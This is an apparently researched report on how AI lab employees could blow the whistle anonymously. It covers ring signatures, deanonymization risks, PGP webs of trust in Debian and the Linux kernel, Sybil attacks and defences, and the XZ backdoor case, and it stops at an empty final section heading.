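A list of 1,000 names can give an anonymity set smaller than 1,000. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, a blog post about existing software, includes a message that provably came from either the post's writer or Edward Snowden, and readers will easily guess that it was the writer. If a statement describes a meeting that only 12 of the 1,000 people attended, the other 988 names add little anonymity. The signer should list people who could plausibly have known the message's contents and written it.

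An anonymous proof may still reveal information about its holder. *zk-X509* (2026), a system for making anonymous proofs from ordinary certificates, hides which authority issued the certificate, because naming a Korean or an Estonian authority would reveal the holder's likely country. It also recommends random delays before submitting a proof, since the time of submission can suggest where the holder works.

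Writing style is harder to hide. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who tests a text against specific suspects from one who has to search more widely for its author. A ring signature makes the employer the first kind by giving it a list of suspects, and it already has plenty of their writing in internal messages. A signer can have a language model rewrite the statement. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, found that this cut a standard author-identification score (F1) by 60–70% on blogs and reviews. Rewriting helps considerably, but some risk remains, especially if the employer has only a dozen suspects. The signer should also run the model somewhere the employer cannot see the draft.

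Network records can reveal who posted without anyone breaking the cryptography. An employee who visits a whistleblowing site from the office may appear in the company's logs. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes how the Harvard lab's network check disguises the visit as a connection to an ordinary website. Using a personal device on another network keeps the visit out of the office logs, but does not prevent a record of the login itself. If an employer can see that only three employees logged in to StealthNote before a post appeared, the anonymity set is three, however many people work there. This is a particular problem for Google's staff because their employer runs the login service that StealthNote depends on. An employer could also use invented accounts to post praise from "anonymous employees".

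Staff can prove employment without involving their employer by using the Harvard lab's LinkedIn tool, since LinkedIn has already verified their work address. But both ends of an encrypted web connection hold the same keys, so a user could alter the record of what the site sent. As mempirate points out, a third party has to vouch for the record, and whoever checks the proof has to trust that party.

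Repeated statements narrow the set of possible authors further if readers can tell that they come from the same person. Suppose one post reveals that its author works in London, which fits 80 people, and another reveals that they joined after March, which fits 50. Perhaps only six people fit both. A pseudonym or a reused tag makes the posts easy to link, so an employee with several things to say may be safer putting them in one statement. *Ring Signature from Bonsai Tree* (2023) shows a similar mathematical weakness in certain lattice-based ring signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Each signature can leak a negligible amount about the signer's position in the ring, and enough signatures from one member could in theory expose them.

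### Listing colleagues without their consent

A ring signature can attach people's names to a statement they have never seen and may strongly oppose. *A Quick Intro to Ring Signatures* stresses that the signer does this unilaterally and that the people listed cannot undo it. They can say they did not sign, but with a basic ring signature they cannot prove it, and an employer might treat all of them as suspects.

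The usual defense of listing colleagues without their agreement is that it hides the real signer. If colleagues had to agree first, the signer would have to approach them and so reveal the plan. An employer could also forbid its staff to agree, leaving the signer with an empty list. And the signature shows only that one of the people listed signed the statement, not that they all support it.

This reply is convincing when the list includes everyone at a lab who has a key, since being on it reveals almost nothing about any one person. It is weaker when the list has only five names, because the four people who didn't sign may face questioning. A signer who can choose should therefore use the longest plausible list, which protects colleagues as well as the signer. Readers may still mistake the list for a set of endorsements, so a journalist who publishes the signature should explain what it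 proves.

### Why AI labs lack the necessary keys

Ring signatures are quick to compute. Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues (2014) reported in *Crypto-Book* that with 100 keys, signing took 0.56 seconds and checking took 0.38 seconds on the hardware of the time. They are hard to use at AI labs because most employees have no public key that outsiders can connect to their name and employer. If only four people at a lab have published such a key, a ring signature can hide the signer among at most four people.

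Employees have little reason to publish keys only to provide cover for a future whistleblower, and doing so exposes them to being listed. The keys would need another use. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* suggests Nostr, a social network whose users hold their own keys, and describes software that makes ring signatures from them. The software had not had a formal security audit, and the post says it is unlikely that many Anthropic or OpenAI employees will join Nostr. A commenter proposed using the keys behind the messaging app Signal, which lab staff may already have. But the ordinary app does not display those keys, and a journalist would still have to confirm that each contact works at the lab.

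Maheswaran and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by assigning keys to people who had never asked for one. In their system, several independent servers each generate part of a key pair for every social media account. Anyone can look up the public key, but only the account's owner can collect all the parts of the private key, unless every server is dishonest or someone takes over the account.

A similar system could assign a key to every work address at a lab. But the employer controls those addresses and could collect the private keys itself, or see who had collected theirs. To make the signer harder to identify, Maheswaran and colleagues have the servers send invitations to several people whenever one person anonymously asks for a key, in the hope that some of the others will collect theirs too. If none of them does, only the person who wanted to sign has a usable key.

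## Key signing between individuals

Employees can also connect their names to public keys without an employer's help, by certifying one another's keys. Users of the encryption program PGP, which first appeared in 1991, call the resulting network a web of trust. AI lab staff have no comparable public network. The best-documented examples come from two open-source projects: Debian, a free operating system, and the Linux kernel, the core program of Debian and many other systems. Both projects use GnuPG, a free program that follows OpenPGP, the open standard based on PGP.

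### What a signature on a key asserts

An OpenPGP key carries one or more user IDs, each usually a name and an email address. Someone who signs another person's key signs the public key and a user ID together. According to *PGP Key Signing parties* (Gilmore, 2013), the signer is telling any stranger "I know that this key belongs to this identity".

A person who signs someone's key vouches for that person's identity, but not for their honesty or competence. In a 2011 argument on the Linux kernel mailing list, the developer Thomas Gleixner (posting as tglx, 2011) discussed what would follow if Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, signed a colleague's key. Gleixner would be fairly sure that the person using the key was that colleague, but the signature would not entitle the colleague to an account on kernel.org, the project's servers.

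A signature on a key also may not confirm where the key's owner works. Suppose Sam works at lab B and his user ID contains his work email address. A signer who checks only his passport confirms his name but not his job. If Sam resigns, the signature stays on his key. The signer can give the signature an expiry date, or revoke it after learning that Sam has left. An employer issuing its own certificates would already know that he had left.

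### A key-signing meeting, step by step

Suppose Maya, who works at lab A, meets Sam at a conference and agrees to sign his key. Sam has already generated a key pair and printed his name and his key's fingerprint on paper slips. The fingerprint is a hash of the public key, typically 40 hexadecimal digits, and is short enough for people to compare by eye.

Sam gives Maya a slip with his key's fingerprint and shows her his passport. Debian's *Keysigning* requires a key's owner to convince the signer that the name on the key is theirs, usually with a government photo ID, and to confirm that the fingerprint is correct. Sam has to do both in person, because a friend who brought his passport and slip could swap in the fingerprint of another key with Sam's name on it.

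After the meeting, Maya downloads Sam's key from a keyserver, a public directory of keys. Debian lets her search by the last eight hexadecimal digits of the fingerprint. These have only about 4.3 billion combinations, and an attacker can generate keys until one has the right ending, so Maya compares the whole fingerprint with the one on the slip before she signs. GnuPG can record how carefully she checked, and Debian tells signers to choose "casual".

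Maya then returns the signed key to Sam, who can publish it. BayLibre's *PGP keysigning*, a guide to follow after a signing event, recommends the tool caff for this step. Caff emails each signature to the address in the user ID, so only someone who controls that mailbox receives it. This checks that Sam controls the address, which the passport could not confirm. If Sam's key lists two addresses, caff sends one signature to each.

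The meeting alone does not show that Sam holds the private key. Anyone can get public keys and their fingerprints, as jcm and paulj discussed in reader comments on the kernel's new signing system (*kernel.org status*, 2011), so Sam could have copied somebody else's fingerprint onto his slip. Maya can guard against this by encrypting the returned signature with the public key Sam claims, because only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

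### How software decides whether a key is valid

Maya's signature is useful only to people who rely on her judgement. GnuPG therefore keeps two settings separate. Validity is whether a key belongs to the name on it, and owner trust is how far the user relies on the key's owner to check other people's keys. Users choose owner trust, and it stays on their own computers, so Maya can mark a colleague as careless without the colleague finding out.

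By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if the user has signed it personally, or if

F ≥ 1 or M ≥ 3

where F is the number of people who have signed the key and whom the user fully trusts, and M is the number whom the user marginally trusts. A signer counts only if their own key is already valid. The chain of signatures from the user's key to the new key can have at most five steps. Users can change all three limits.

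Suppose Maya has signed the keys of Omar, a colleague at lab A, and of Petra, Quinn and Rosa at lab B. She fully trusts Omar to check keys and marginally trusts the other three. She then receives a signed message from Tess, a stranger who says she works at lab B.

If only Petra and Quinn have signed Tess's key, then F = 0 and M = 2, which is not enough. A signature from Rosa would raise M to 3 and make the key valid. Omar's signature alone would also be enough, since it would make F = 1.

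Suppose Tess signs the key of Uma, another colleague. Maya's software ignores this signature because Maya has not given Tess any owner trust. If Maya gives Tess full owner trust, Uma's key becomes valid, three steps from Maya's own. The chain could extend to two more people if Maya fully trusted each signer, but GnuPG would reject a third person's key because it would be six steps away.

The arithmetic treats signatures as independent even when they are not. If Petra, Quinn and Rosa all checked the same forged passport, M is still 3. A fully trusted signer like Omar is riskier still, since one mistake by him is enough to make a false key valid.

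### Practice in Debian and the Linux kernel

Debian wants first-hand evidence of identity and tells developers never to sign for someone they have not met. It acknowledges that some signers ask for more than a government ID because they know IDs are easy to forge. It also warns developers against cutting corners to collect more signatures.

The kernel developers built their present system after intruders broke into kernel.org in 2011. Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* explains that the administrators have since assumed that any part of the infrastructure could be compromised at any time, and that users should therefore trust the developers and never the servers. Developers sign each official release on their own machines, so an intruder on the server cannot sign a replacement.

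This rule gives attackers more reason to target the developers' computers. A PGP key is usually a bundle of several keys, and only one, the certify key, can sign other people's keys. Ryabitsev advises developers to keep the certify key offline and the everyday signing key on a smartcard. A thief who gets only the everyday key can forge the developer's releases but cannot sign an accomplice's key.

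The new system started with a disagreement about identity documents. One developer complained that in-person signing was impractical for people who lived far from other core developers. Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, replied that colleagues who knew him would probably sign his key over the phone. Bunk (2011), in *kernel.org status*, asked whether Anvin had ever checked the developer's passport, and objected to signing without such a check, no matter how long two people had known each other.

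Kernel.org eventually chose to base key signatures on acquaintance rather than identity documents. *Getting a kernel.org account* defines a signature as meaning "I have worked with this person" and says that the aim is not to verify government credentials. An applicant for an account needs signatures from at least two account holders. A signature therefore means something different in the kernel community than in Debian, so an outsider has to know which community's rule the signer followed.

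Kernel developers can also sign keys by video. The applicant sends the public key in advance, and the signers must have met the applicant before or worked with them for some time. During the call they recognise the applicant's face or talk about shared work, and the applicant reads the fingerprint aloud. Kernel.org tells signers to insist on a webcam and to watch for deepfakes. Questions about past patches offer limited protection, because an impostor can study the public mailing lists where much of the kernel's discussion takes place. Asking about a private conversation at a conference would be a better test.

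*Maintaining the kernel's web of trust* (Corbet, 2019) reports that the kernel community began managing its own keys in 2019, after attacks on public keyservers. Developers who want to add their key to the collection need a signature from at least one person already in it, so that administrators can trace every key back to Torvalds. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* tells users to give Torvalds's key full owner trust and supplies a script that updates their copies of the keys every night. The kernel's web therefore has something close to a single trust root, although individual developers still do the vouching.

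### How many developers sign their work

Programmers record software changes in units called commits, usually with a tool named Git. The author's name on a commit is free text, so anyone can type a colleague's name. A signature connects the commit to a key, but most programmers don't sign their commits themselves.

Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, examined 60 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 15 each from machine learning, databases, security and web development. Between April 2020 and December 2024 these projects received 869,437 commits, of which 33.27% had a signature that GitHub could verify. But GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website. After the researchers removed those commits and bot commits, 399,520 remained, of which 38,586 (just under 10%) had a verified signature. In the database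 project Redis, 2,784 commits had verified signatures, but only one of these was pushed directly by a person.

The machine-learning projects, which included PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and OpenAI's Gym, had the lowest rate, at 2.55% of commits. Only 82 of their 1,723 committers had any verified commit, compared with 173 of 936 in the security projects. Not all of the machine-learning committers work at AI labs, but the figures suggest that a web of trust for lab staff would have few existing keys to build on.

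In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) used a much larger collection, World of Code, which gathers public code from many sites. Of its 5.87 billion commits, 17.59% are signed. Automatic signing inflates this figure too. Of 62.6 million authors, about half appear only on commits signed with a shared platform key, and 0.74% have a personal key.

Even 0.74% may be too high, because Mockus counted a key as personal if it signed for no more than 50 author names, and some small teams' keys will have met that test. Of the keys used under two names that an existing identity map had treated as different people, the analysis classed about 72% as shared. A key's owner can also be hard to identify. Of 398 personal keys picked at random, only 78 were on the Ubuntu keyserver, and 39 of those listed an email address that matched the commit's author.

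The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Sharma and Kancherla counted signatures that GitHub accepted in 60 selected projects, while Mockus counted signatures present in a very large collection without verifying each one. Neither study measured whether signers belonged to a web of trust. GitHub checks a signature against keys registered to an account, so a programmer can get a "Verified" badge without anyone vouching for them.

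### Objections to key signing

One objection is that amateurs can't judge identity documents. The essay *Key signing parties considered useless* argues that few people at a signing event know all the security features of their own country's documents. Attendees are even less likely to recognise a fake from another country. If the signer can't detect a forgery, the document adds little to the person's own word. The essay doesn't test how often forgeries succeed, but its premise is plausible, and Debian concedes that IDs are easy to forge.

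Debian lets signers demand more evidence, while the kernel project relies on shared work. The kernel's approach is stronger, since someone who has worked with a developer for years knows far more about them than a passport shows. However, it does not establish a legal name, and it leaves out newcomers, who may be competent and honest but have not yet worked with two members.

Another objection is that a stranger's signature gives a checker little assurance. A signature helps only if the checker has some reason to rely on the signer, and most signatures in a large network come from people the checker has never heard of. Gilmore, who supports key signing, agrees that this is a problem at conferences, where a signature from a fellow attendee might show only that the person attended, which the organisers could certify themselves. If Gilmore knew four of the dozen people at a signing party, Gilmore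 would sign only those four people's keys. Signing only for acquaintances makes each signature more meaningful, but the network grows more slowly, and people who live far away or cannot afford to travel find it harder to join. Video calls help only those who already know a member.

*Key signing parties considered useless* proposes a simpler test. The signer sends an encrypted email to the address on the key, and the owner decrypts it, replies and confirms through another channel. This shows that the same person controls the mailbox and the key. According to the essay, this is enough for most purposes, partly because an impostor with a new key in Torvalds's name would soon fail, since Torvalds could use his existing key to warn everybody.

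That defence works less well for an AI lab employee who has never published a key, because there is no older key to compare with the impostor's. But the ability to receive a message at the lab's own domain is better evidence of employment than a passport. The email test is a useful addition to a colleague's signature when checking staff, though it has the same weaknesses as any mailbox check.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, from the Linux Foundation's digital identity and blockchain group, LF Decentralized Trust, points out that a web of trust is useful only if others can see who signed whose key. People may have good reasons to keep some of those relationships private. The Linux kernel project, for example, publishes graphs of trust paths to Linus Torvalds, and *The kernel.org keysigning map* lists the locations and email addresses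 of developers who volunteer to sign keys.

Kernel developers already work together in public, so observers learn relatively little from the graph of who has signed whose key. They would learn more from a graph connecting staff at rival AI labs. Signatures are dated, so an employer investigating a leak could see that one of its engineers had met three people from a competitor the week before. GnuPG lets users make local signatures that they do not share, but then nobody else can rely on them.

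### The Linux Foundation's replacement plan

In October 2024 the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports kernel development, asked its members for a more private system. Its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, cited the XZ attack, in which someone spent years gaining trust as a contributor to a widely used Linux utility before adding malicious code. The resulting work goes by the names First Person Project and Linux ID.

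The plan combines two kinds of signed credential. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real, unique person without revealing who they are. A relationship credential records that one person vouches for another. Affinidi, which is building much of the software, explains in *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* that an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation could establish a contributor's identity. A trusted maintainer could then issue a relationship credential that expires after a set time or that the maintainer can revoke.

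Two people who connect create identifiers that they use only with each other, so an observer cannot simply combine all their relationships into one public graph. They can also replace their keys without losing the relationship, whereas a PGP user who replaces the main key has to collect signatures again. A community such as the kernel project could issue membership credentials that developers could use to prove their standing to another project.

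When the kernel developer Leemhuis posted an extract from the plan online, another user asked whether this was just the 30-year-old web of trust again. In one important respect it is, since the system still depends on maintainers vouching for people they know. The new credentials make vouching more private and easier to withdraw, but they don't help maintainers judge whom to trust. A personhood credential also wouldn't stop a real person with bad intentions. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, says that the system only makes attacks harder. The employer check fails if the company has hired someone under a false name, as in the North Korean cases.

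The system is still a proposal, though it has working demonstrations. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) said a February session would show how the credentials "are being implemented" to replace the kernel's web of trust, but Affinidi wrote afterwards that Linux ID was "still being explored". The working group had not finished its specifications then. Kernel maintainers examined the tools at a workshop in the same week as the session, according to Applied Social Media Lab's *ASML Presents at the Linux Foundation Summit Week* (2026).

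The organisers had tried the technology a few days earlier at an event with 200 attendees. LF Decentralized Trust counted more than 650 new connections between people and more than 250 between people and AI agents, but Affinidi counted 251 connections between attendees and 148 relationship credentials. One of the two organisations may have mislabelled a figure. Neither count shows whether the system would stop an impostor.

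Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab released a related app, the Keyring wallet, in April. Its principal engineer suggested that several relationships and verified social media accounts might together prove that someone is a real person, without a government document. Biometric Update's *Harvard, Linux Foundation launch open-source wallet for selective data sharing* describes this idea as still a hypothesis. The lab's product leader warned that companies and governments have little incentive to issue or accept such credentials, because they profit from controlling people's data.

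Reed, Gore and Montgomery were due to present the system in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (2026) at a Linux conference in Prague on 7 October 2026, as ready for kernel.org to adopt. The Linux Foundation had aimed to give maintainers a version to review at their summit the next day. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that the summit went ahead. At the end of October, kernel.org was still telling developers to get their PGP keys signed by someone whose key was already in its collection.

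## Sparse trust networks and invented people

The reliability of a web of trust depends on how its signatures connect people and how carefully each signer checked identities. If every path between two groups runs through a few individuals, an attacker can target them. If members can vouch for newcomers, a dishonest member can vouch for people who don't exist.

### Paths and cuts

A web of trust is a directed graph in which each key is a point and each signature is an arrow from the signer's key to the key they signed. If Maya signs Sam's key, people who rely on Maya can reach Sam's key, but people who rely on Sam cannot reach Maya's until he signs it.

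Path length is the number of signatures on a trust path. A strongly connected set is a group of keys with a trust path from every key to every other. Two paths between the same people are disjoint if they have nobody else in common. The minimum cut is the smallest number of intermediate people whose removal would break every path from one person to another.

By Menger's theorem (1927), the minimum cut equals the largest number of disjoint paths, unless the first person has signed the second's key directly. Someone who finds three disjoint paths to a stranger's key therefore knows that an attacker must corrupt at least three people to control all three paths.

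### Two labs joined by three signatures

Suppose labs A and B each have 1,000 staff, and everyone has signed the keys of all their colleagues. That makes 999,000 signatures inside each lab. At a conference, three people from lab A each exchange key signatures with a different person from lab B. Anyone at lab A can now reach anyone at lab B in three signatures or fewer. This lets a million cross-lab pairs of people verify each other, but they all depend on the same three links.

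An attacker who controls those links controls every path between the labs. Suppose the attacker steals the private keys of the three signers at lab A. The attacker could revoke their signatures, which would cut the labs off from each other. More subtly, the attacker could leave the real signatures alone and sign a false key in the name of Tess, who works at lab B. Maya would then find three disjoint paths to the false key, as many as she finds to Tess's real one. The 999,000 signatures inside lab B don't help her, because she can reach them only through the stolen keys.

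Maya could refuse any lab B key that has fewer than two disjoint paths leading to it, which would stop an attacker with one stolen key. But there are only three links, so if she required three paths, a single lost key would leave her unable to verify most of lab B. More cross-signatures would ease this trade-off, and a bridge authority that connects the labs' own certificate systems might too.

### How thin networks fall apart

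Few employees would sign 999 keys. A standard model of random networks shows how many links people need. Let c be the average number of links per person and S the fraction of people in the largest connected group. The model treats links as mutual and places them at random. A person is outside the group only if none of their links leads into it, and in a large network the chance of that is exp(−cS). This gives

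S = 1 − exp(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, so the network consists of small fragments. If c is above 1, a single large group appears and grows quickly as c increases.

One-way signatures make the condition stricter, because a person must both reach the group and be reachable from it. If each person gives and receives an average of c signatures, the strongly connected fraction is S².

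| Average per person (c) | Largest group, mutual links | Strongly connected set, one-way signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

A network can therefore look well connected until shortly before it breaks up. If people have three mutual links each and half of the links expire, the largest group shrinks from 94% to 58% of the network. If a third of the remaining links then expire, c falls to 1 and the group breaks up.

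Real friendship and employment networks differ from this model because people don't choose their links at random. Employees mostly know their own teams, friends have friends in common, and a few enthusiasts sign hundreds of keys. Many links in a close circle only join people who were already connected through others, so they do less to hold a large network together than the same number of random links would.

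*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analysed the keys on public keyservers as of December 2009. Of 2.7 million keys, only 325,410 were valid and had given or received a valid signature. Those keys had 816,785 signatures, an average of 2.51 each. In a random network with that average, the largest strongly connected set would contain about 80% of the keys. The actual set contained about 45,000 keys, or 14%.

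Inside that set, two people linked to the same person had roughly a 46% chance of being linked to each other. In a random network of similar size and density, the chance would be far below 1%. GnuPG's default limit of five steps made the set less useful still, since three-quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500 others. Most keys also had only one or two incoming signatures, so a checker often had to rely entirely on a single path.

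On the other hand, the set was hard to break up. Ulrich and colleagues had to delete 14,000 keys at random, or about 5,000 of the best-connected ones, to halve it. The set didn't depend on a few people, whereas the connection between labs A and B depends on three pairs. But deleting keys tests only whether paths survive, not whether they lead to the right person.

### The kernel network without SHA-1

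A network can also lose most of its usable signatures without anyone leaving. Kleine-König warned in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* that many of the Linux kernel developers' signatures rely on SHA-1, an old hash function that GnuPG and other OpenPGP programs no longer treat as secure. In a 2025 analysis of the kernel's collection of keys, Kleine-König found that 6,045 of the 7,976 valid signatures (76%) used SHA-1. Excluding them shrank the strongly connected set from 358 keys to 94.

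A signature covers the hash of a key and a name. With SHA-1, an attacker can prepare two identities with the same hash, ask people to sign the harmless one, and then attach their signatures to the other. The attacker has to prepare both identities before the signing, so the attack doesn't work on signatures that two honest developers exchanged years ago. But a checker can't easily tell which old signatures are safe, so rejecting all of them is a reasonable precaution.

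The fall from 358 to 94 means that far fewer developers can verify one another, and that there are fewer alternatives if a key on a path is lost or stolen. The other 264 developers may still be verifiable. According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, the project needs a path from Linus Torvalds's key to each developer's, and a developer can have such a path without having a path back to his.

Kleine-König wrote that removing the SHA-1 signatures degraded the paths to Kleine-König's own key and that some other developers fared worse. The project's diagrams show only the four shortest disjoint paths to each key, so a developer may lose several longer paths without any visible change in the diagram.

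To repair the network, developers have to re-sign one another's keys with a newer hash function. Kleine-König encouraged them to join a key-signing session at a conference in Nice. The change log of *Kernel developers PGP keys*, the project's public collection, shows that Kleine-König removed SHA-1 signatures, including some that an update had added by mistake.

### Confidence along a path

Confidence falls with each step even when a path is intact. Suppose every signature has a 95% chance of being sound, meaning that the signer was honest and checked the right person, and suppose the chances are independent. A path of five signatures, the longest that GnuPG accepts by default, is sound throughout with probability

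0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If each signature is 90% reliable, a chain of five is only about 59% reliable. In the kernel developers' 2011 argument about key signing, Valdis Kletnieks took the stricter view that identity is reliable only one hop away. Two signatures at 95% still give about 90%, so the arithmetic alone doesn't justify that limit. But people usually know how careful their acquaintances are and can only guess about their acquaintances' acquaintances.

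A second five-step path raises the chance that at least one is sound to

1 − (1 − 0.77)² ≈ 0.95

This holds only if the paths are independent. If they share their last signature, the figure drops to about 0.92. Extra paths through that signature cannot raise the figure above 0.95, because they all fail if that signature is wrong.

Disjoint paths can still fail for the same reason. Suppose three colleagues at lab B sign a new engineer's key. If each had an independent 10% chance of accepting an impostor, all three would be fooled only once in 1,000 cases. In practice, they probably believe the engineer's name because the company does. If there is a 3% chance that the company hired someone under a false name, the chance that all three are wrong is also at least 3%, or at least 30 times as high. Signatures from fifty more colleagues would not reduce that risk. A signature from a former classmate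 who has known the engineer for ten years would be much stronger evidence.

Signatures from a single event can have the same weakness. Ulrich and colleagues used software to find close communities within the OpenPGP network. With one method, the signatures in about 40% of the communities dated from within 30 days of each other, as they would after a key-signing party. With another method, the share was only 12–14%, so the true figure is uncertain.

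### Sybil attacks

An attacker can also invent the signers. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent people. Douceur's 2002 Microsoft Research paper, *The Sybil Attack*, proved that these attacks are difficult to prevent without a central authority.

Douceur considered a computer that knows others only through their messages. It can test newcomers itself, for instance by setting a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, but an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass as any number of participants.

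The computer can instead accept anyone for whom q existing members vouch. In that case, q dishonest members can introduce an unlimited number of invented people. Even a single attacker with ordinary resources can exploit the system if its honest members test newcomers at different times. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of q members, and the number of false identities that get in is

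number of honest members ÷ q, rounded down

With 1,000 honest members and three vouchers per newcomer, one attacker could become 333 people.

Douceur was writing about computers, but people have one resource that is hard to multiply, their physical presence, because nobody can be two people in the same room at once. A key-signing party that everyone attends together is therefore the kind of simultaneous test that Douceur's proofs require. A series of private video calls is weaker, since one person could appear under different names on different days, unless the people on the calls compare recordings.

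The kernel project's collection of keys accepts a new key with just one signature from an existing member, so q is 1. One dishonest developer could in principle bring in any number of invented colleagues. The administrators could later trace all the false keys to that developer, which would help with cleanup but would not prevent the keys from being added.

Ulrich and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely to fool individual OpenPGP users, because few of them would give owner trust to a stranger. This caution is a good defence for someone who decides whom to trust one person at a time, but it doesn't protect someone who accepts a whole list of members, such as a reader of an open letter with 1,000 names.

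Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found this to be the most commonly cited remedy, but pointed out that Douceur offers no method to ensure that the authority gives each person only one identity. An employer comes close to being such an authority, but it can invent staff, so a rival lab has reason to want other evidence.

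### Using real relationships to limit an attacker

Other researchers have tried to manage without an authority, assuming that attackers can easily invent people but will struggle to win real people's trust. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) describes a network in which each link joins two people who know and trust each other. A link between an honest person and an invented one is called an attack edge. An attacker who has deceived three people has three attack edges, however many people the attacker has invented.

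In SybilGuard, members check newcomers by comparing routes through the network. Each member makes a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. One route starts along each of a member's links and follows other members' tables for w steps. A member accepts a newcomer if at least half of the member's routes cross any of the newcomer's routes.

Two honest people's routes will probably cross somewhere. An invented person's routes can reach the honest part of the network only through an attack edge. Because the tables are fixed, routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge and stay together. Only one route can cross a given link as its first step, one as its second, and so on up to w. With g attack edges, a member will therefore, with high probability, accept at most

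g × w

invented people. In simulations with a million users, Yu and colleagues needed routes of about 2,000 steps. Ten attack edges could then admit up to 20,000 invented people, or 2% of the network. The necessary length grows roughly in line with √n × log n, where n is the number of users. Scaling down to the 2,000 employees of labs A and B gives routes of about 50 steps, so three deceived employees could let in about 150 invented ones.

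*A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) lists three assumptions behind most of these defences: there are few attack edges, at least one member is known to be honest, and the honest part of the network is "fast-mixing". In a fast-mixing network, someone who follows links at random soon has about the same chance of being at any given point, wherever they started. Two later systems, SybilInfer and SybilRank, make the same assumptions. SybilInfer estimates where the honest part of the network ends, and SybilRank ranks members by how likely they are to be fake.

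The trust network connecting labs A and B is not fast-mixing. If each employee has about ten links to colleagues, only three of the roughly 10,000 steps a route can take from an employee at lab A lead to lab B. A 50-step route from lab A will cross to lab B about 1.5% of the time. Most routes from the two labs will never meet, so SybilGuard would reject most of lab B's real staff. From lab A, a competitor with three cross-signatures looks the same as a group of invented people connected by three attack edges.

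Several measurements suggest that slow mixing is common. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) reports that some real networks mix slowly, and that they mix much faster if researchers first delete the people with the fewest links. The evaluation of SybilGuard and similar systems deleted these people, and so left out many of those the method handles worst, who at an AI lab would include recent recruits.

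*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes research showing that, in effect, these systems all rank people by how well connected they are to the person checking. An attacker who has befriended someone on Maya's team could therefore rank above an honest stranger at lab B.

Evidence from two social networks weakens the assumption that attackers befriend few real users. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) cites research on half a million fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. The accounts rarely linked to one another and instead tried to befriend real users. *SybilFrame* (2015) reports that some real Twitter users followed back anyone who followed them, which gave fake accounts many links to real users.

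This evidence counts less against a web of trust among colleagues, because people can link to each other on those sites with a click. Yu and colleagues meant links to represent strong trust, and each pair agrees a secret key outside the system, for instance by phone. They also have each member limit their number of links, to 30 for example, so that one hijacked account adds at most 30 attack edges. The Linux kernel requires signers to have worked with a person, which is much closer to strong trust than a social network link is. The mixing problem remains, however, and a patient attacker can also build a working relationship.

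### The XZ backdoor

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the best-known case of patiently earned trust. Lasse Collin created XZ, a file-compression tool that many Linux systems use, and maintained it as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin's mailing list a small, harmless improvement, and then sent many other useful ones.

In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that the project was moving too slowly. When Collin mentioned health problems, they urged him to hand it over. Many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to help Jia Tan. This was a small Sybil attack, in which a few invented people gave one overworked man the impression that the community wanted a new maintainer.

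By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, 28 months after the first message, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Another apparent persona, Hans Jansen, then pressed Debian to adopt an updated version. The backdoor had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora when Andres Freund, a software developer, found it and warned the public on 29 March.

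Signatures gave no protection, because checking one would have correctly shown that the file came from Jia Tan. In *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), a statement published under his username, Collin confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored release files. Fedora had added Jia Tan's public key to its XZ package in May 2023, and Persson observed on a Fedora mailing list that the older and newer files had apparently been signed with the same key.

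SybilGuard would not have helped either, because it only limits how many invented people are accepted. Jia Tan needed just one trusted account, and one relationship with Collin was enough to get it.

The kernel project's standard for signing keys would not have exposed Jia Tan as an invented person either. After two years of working with Jia Tan, Collin could truthfully have signed a statement that they had worked together. On 20 March 2024, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the XZ code inside the Linux kernel. A key signature would not have obliged anyone to accept the proposal, but the trust Jia Tan had earned in XZ was already beginning to carry over to the kernel.

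A passport check at a face-to-face meeting would have made the attack harder. Somebody would have had to appear as Jia Tan, and Collin could later have described that person to investigators. An attacker working alone might have given up. But LF Decentralized Trust considers a state the most likely culprit, and a state could send an employee with a genuine passport in a false name.

Reed and colleagues cite XZ as a reason to adopt proofs of personhood. These could have exposed the accounts that complained to Collin if one person was behind them all, but only if he had ignored complaints from anyone without such a proof. Few volunteer projects would want to demand one from everybody who reports a problem. A team of four real people could still have sent the same emails, and Jia Tan, if a real person, would also have passed the check.

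Finding the backdoor required someone to examine the software. The altered script that installed it was in the release file but not in the public source code, so comparing the two would have revealed the script. Cox notes that XZ's releases normally included many files that were not in the public source code, so a reviewer would also have had to read the script and notice that it differed from the usual version.

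## Cross-certification and shared trust roots

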